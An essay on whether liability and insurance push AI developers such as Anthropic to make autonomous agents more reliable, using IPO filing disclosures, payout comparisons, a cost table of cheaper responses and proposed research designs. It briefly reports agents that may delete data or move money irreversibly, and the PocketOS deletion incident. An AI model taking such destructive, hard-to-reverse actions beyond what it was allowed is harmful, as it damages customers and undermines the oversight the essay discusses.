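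According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do. It also considers the law unsettled on whether an agent's actions will be treated as a product or a service, and on when those actions bind the company that deployed the agent.

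This doubt gives Anthropic more reason to prevent failures than its standard terms suggest. Suppose a developer is liable for a customer's $2 million loss, and the contract caps its payment at $120,000. With a 10% chance that a court sets the cap aside, the developer would pay $308,000 on average, more than two and a half times the cap.

Anthropic also sells agentic tools that can run for days with little supervision and keep deep access to customers' systems, which makes such claims possible. The company acknowledged that an agent might delete data or move money in ways that are hard to reverse.

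Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has given some indemnities without a cap and that its directors' and officers' insurance has become more expensive. Neither is clearly tied to how reliable its agents are. The indemnity in Anthropic's standard terms covers intellectual property, not agents' mistakes, and directors' and officers' insurance often costs more when a company prepares to go public.

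EconoFact reported that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic could afford to do this for most claims. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company has about $131 billion on hand, 13 times the largest policy that Weil thought a developer could buy. But Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, so paying a very large claim would leave less money for those plans.

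A developer that pays its own claims avoids the moral hazard of insurance, because it keeps all the money it saves by preventing a claim. But it has no insurer to test its models or notice that other developers have found a better safeguard.

### Payouts and revenue

Anthropic's best-known payout is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a copyright case over pirated books. Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so the settlement equals about eight days of revenue at that rate. But it was more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic agreed to settle, which was $1.4 billion.

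The case concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, not anything an agent did. The settlement therefore shows that the law can impose a large cost on a developer, but not that it does so when agents are unreliable. Air Canada had to pay only C$812 for its chatbot's mistake, and it was liable as the deployer, not the developer.

A payout's size relative to revenue shows whether a developer can afford it, but the developer's incentive to prevent mistakes depends on how much of the payout it would avoid. Suppose a developer expects to pay $1.5 billion for agents' mistakes once every ten years, or $150 million a year on average. Research that halved the risk would be worth up to $75 million a year to the developer, even though that is only about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at the 2026 rate.

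Premiums put less pressure on a developer as large as Anthropic. Gallagher cites a forecast that the market for standalone AI liability insurance could reach $4.8 billion by 2032. Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher, at about $5.7 billion. Premium discounts are much more likely to influence a small vendor, whose insurance may cost as much as employing an engineer.

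### Other reasons to make agents reliable

Companies that spend more on reliability may do so for reasons other than insurance and liability. Railway, for example, made deletions safer within days of the PocketOS incident, though no insurer or court is known to have required it. Public embarrassment and the risk of losing customers were apparently enough to prompt the change.

Losing customers' trust could cost Anthropic far more than any known payout. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects agents' failures to hurt the company through slower deployments, tighter regulation, higher security costs and damaged trust, as well as legal claims. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes put the company's value at $965 billion, based on its latest funding round. If an incident reduced that by 1%, its owners would lose $9.65 billion, more than six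 times the copyright settlement. Part of that fall could reflect lawsuits that investors expected, so the effects of reputation and liability are hard to separate.

Competition can work against reliability too. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, which could weaken its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. Customers can see at once that a rival has released a more capable model, but they reward a developer for reliability only if they can recognise it.

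Governments may have more influence than insurers. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic named government action as a threat to its revenue and reputation. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission has an open inquiry into the company. Deployers also worry about regulation. Dataiku, which sells AI software, surveyed 500 chief executives for *The High-Stakes Reality of Leading With AI*, and 37% said they had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty over regulation.

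Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise is voluntary, but it could lead auditors to look for failures that have never caused a claim. It will also make the effect of liability harder to measure, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. If these companies spend more on reliability in 2027, either change could explain it.

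### Cheaper responses

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes can reduce the cost without making the agent more reliable. If the owner of the agent that causes $80,000 of losses a year bears all of them, the owner could halve what it pays in any of five ways.

| Response | Yearly cost | Owner's total cost, including mistakes | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the agent | $30,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 |
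| Have a human approve the riskiest actions | $20,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | $15,000 | $55,000 | $40,000 |
| Stop using it for the riskiest tasks | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Add disclaimers | $5,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 |

The costs are invented, but their order is plausible. The disclaimer costs the owner the least and is the worst for everyone else, because it moves $40,000 of losses to customers without preventing any. The rulings against Air Canada and Google show that courts have limited this option.

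Human approval, narrower permissions and withdrawal all prevent harm and are often sensible, but they can also remove the reason to fix the agent. If $40,000 of losses remain once a human approves the riskiest actions, a $30,000 fix that halves those losses would save only $20,000. The owner won't buy it, so the agent stays as unreliable as before. A person who has to read 1,000 requests to catch one mistake may also stop reading them carefully.

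These responses become less attractive as companies use agents more. If the agent does ten times as many tasks, its mistakes cost $800,000 a year and the human approvals cost $200,000, because people have to check ten times as many actions. A software fix might still cost $30,000, which would bring the owner's total cost to $430,000, compared with $600,000 for human approval. Liability may therefore improve reliability more in the future than it does now, if companies still bear the losses.

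Tight restrictions can also push employees towards tools the company hasn't approved. In Dataiku's survey, 94% of chief executives suspected that their employees already used such tools. An insurer that checks only the approved agent would miss any mistakes made with unapproved ones.

### Data that would isolate the effect

To measure the effect of insurance, researchers would need failure rates for the same agents before and after their vendors bought cover, and for similar agents from uninsured vendors over the same period. Suppose the share of new attacks that succeed falls from 25% to 5% among insured vendors and from 25% to 15% among uninsured ones. If the two groups were otherwise alike, insurance would account for 10 of the 20 percentage points by which the insured vendors' rate fell. The uninsured group is needed because models are improving anyway. Trout and colleagues report steady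 gains in benchmark scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty from one generation of models to the next.

The two groups probably wouldn't be alike, since vendors choose whether to buy insurance. The new AI exclusions may offer a fairer comparison because companies renew their policies at different times. If one company loses its silent cover in January and a similar one loses it in July, researchers could compare what each spends on its agents between those months. An insurer could run a better test by offering a larger discount for a particular safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its applicants. If that half installed the safeguard more often and then had fewer failures per task than the other half, the discount would be the likely cause.

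Researchers would also need companies to separate what they spend on testing and repairs from what they spend on lawyers and paperwork. To measure failures, researchers would have to give the agents tasks with known answers, since nobody files claims for mistakes that go unnoticed.
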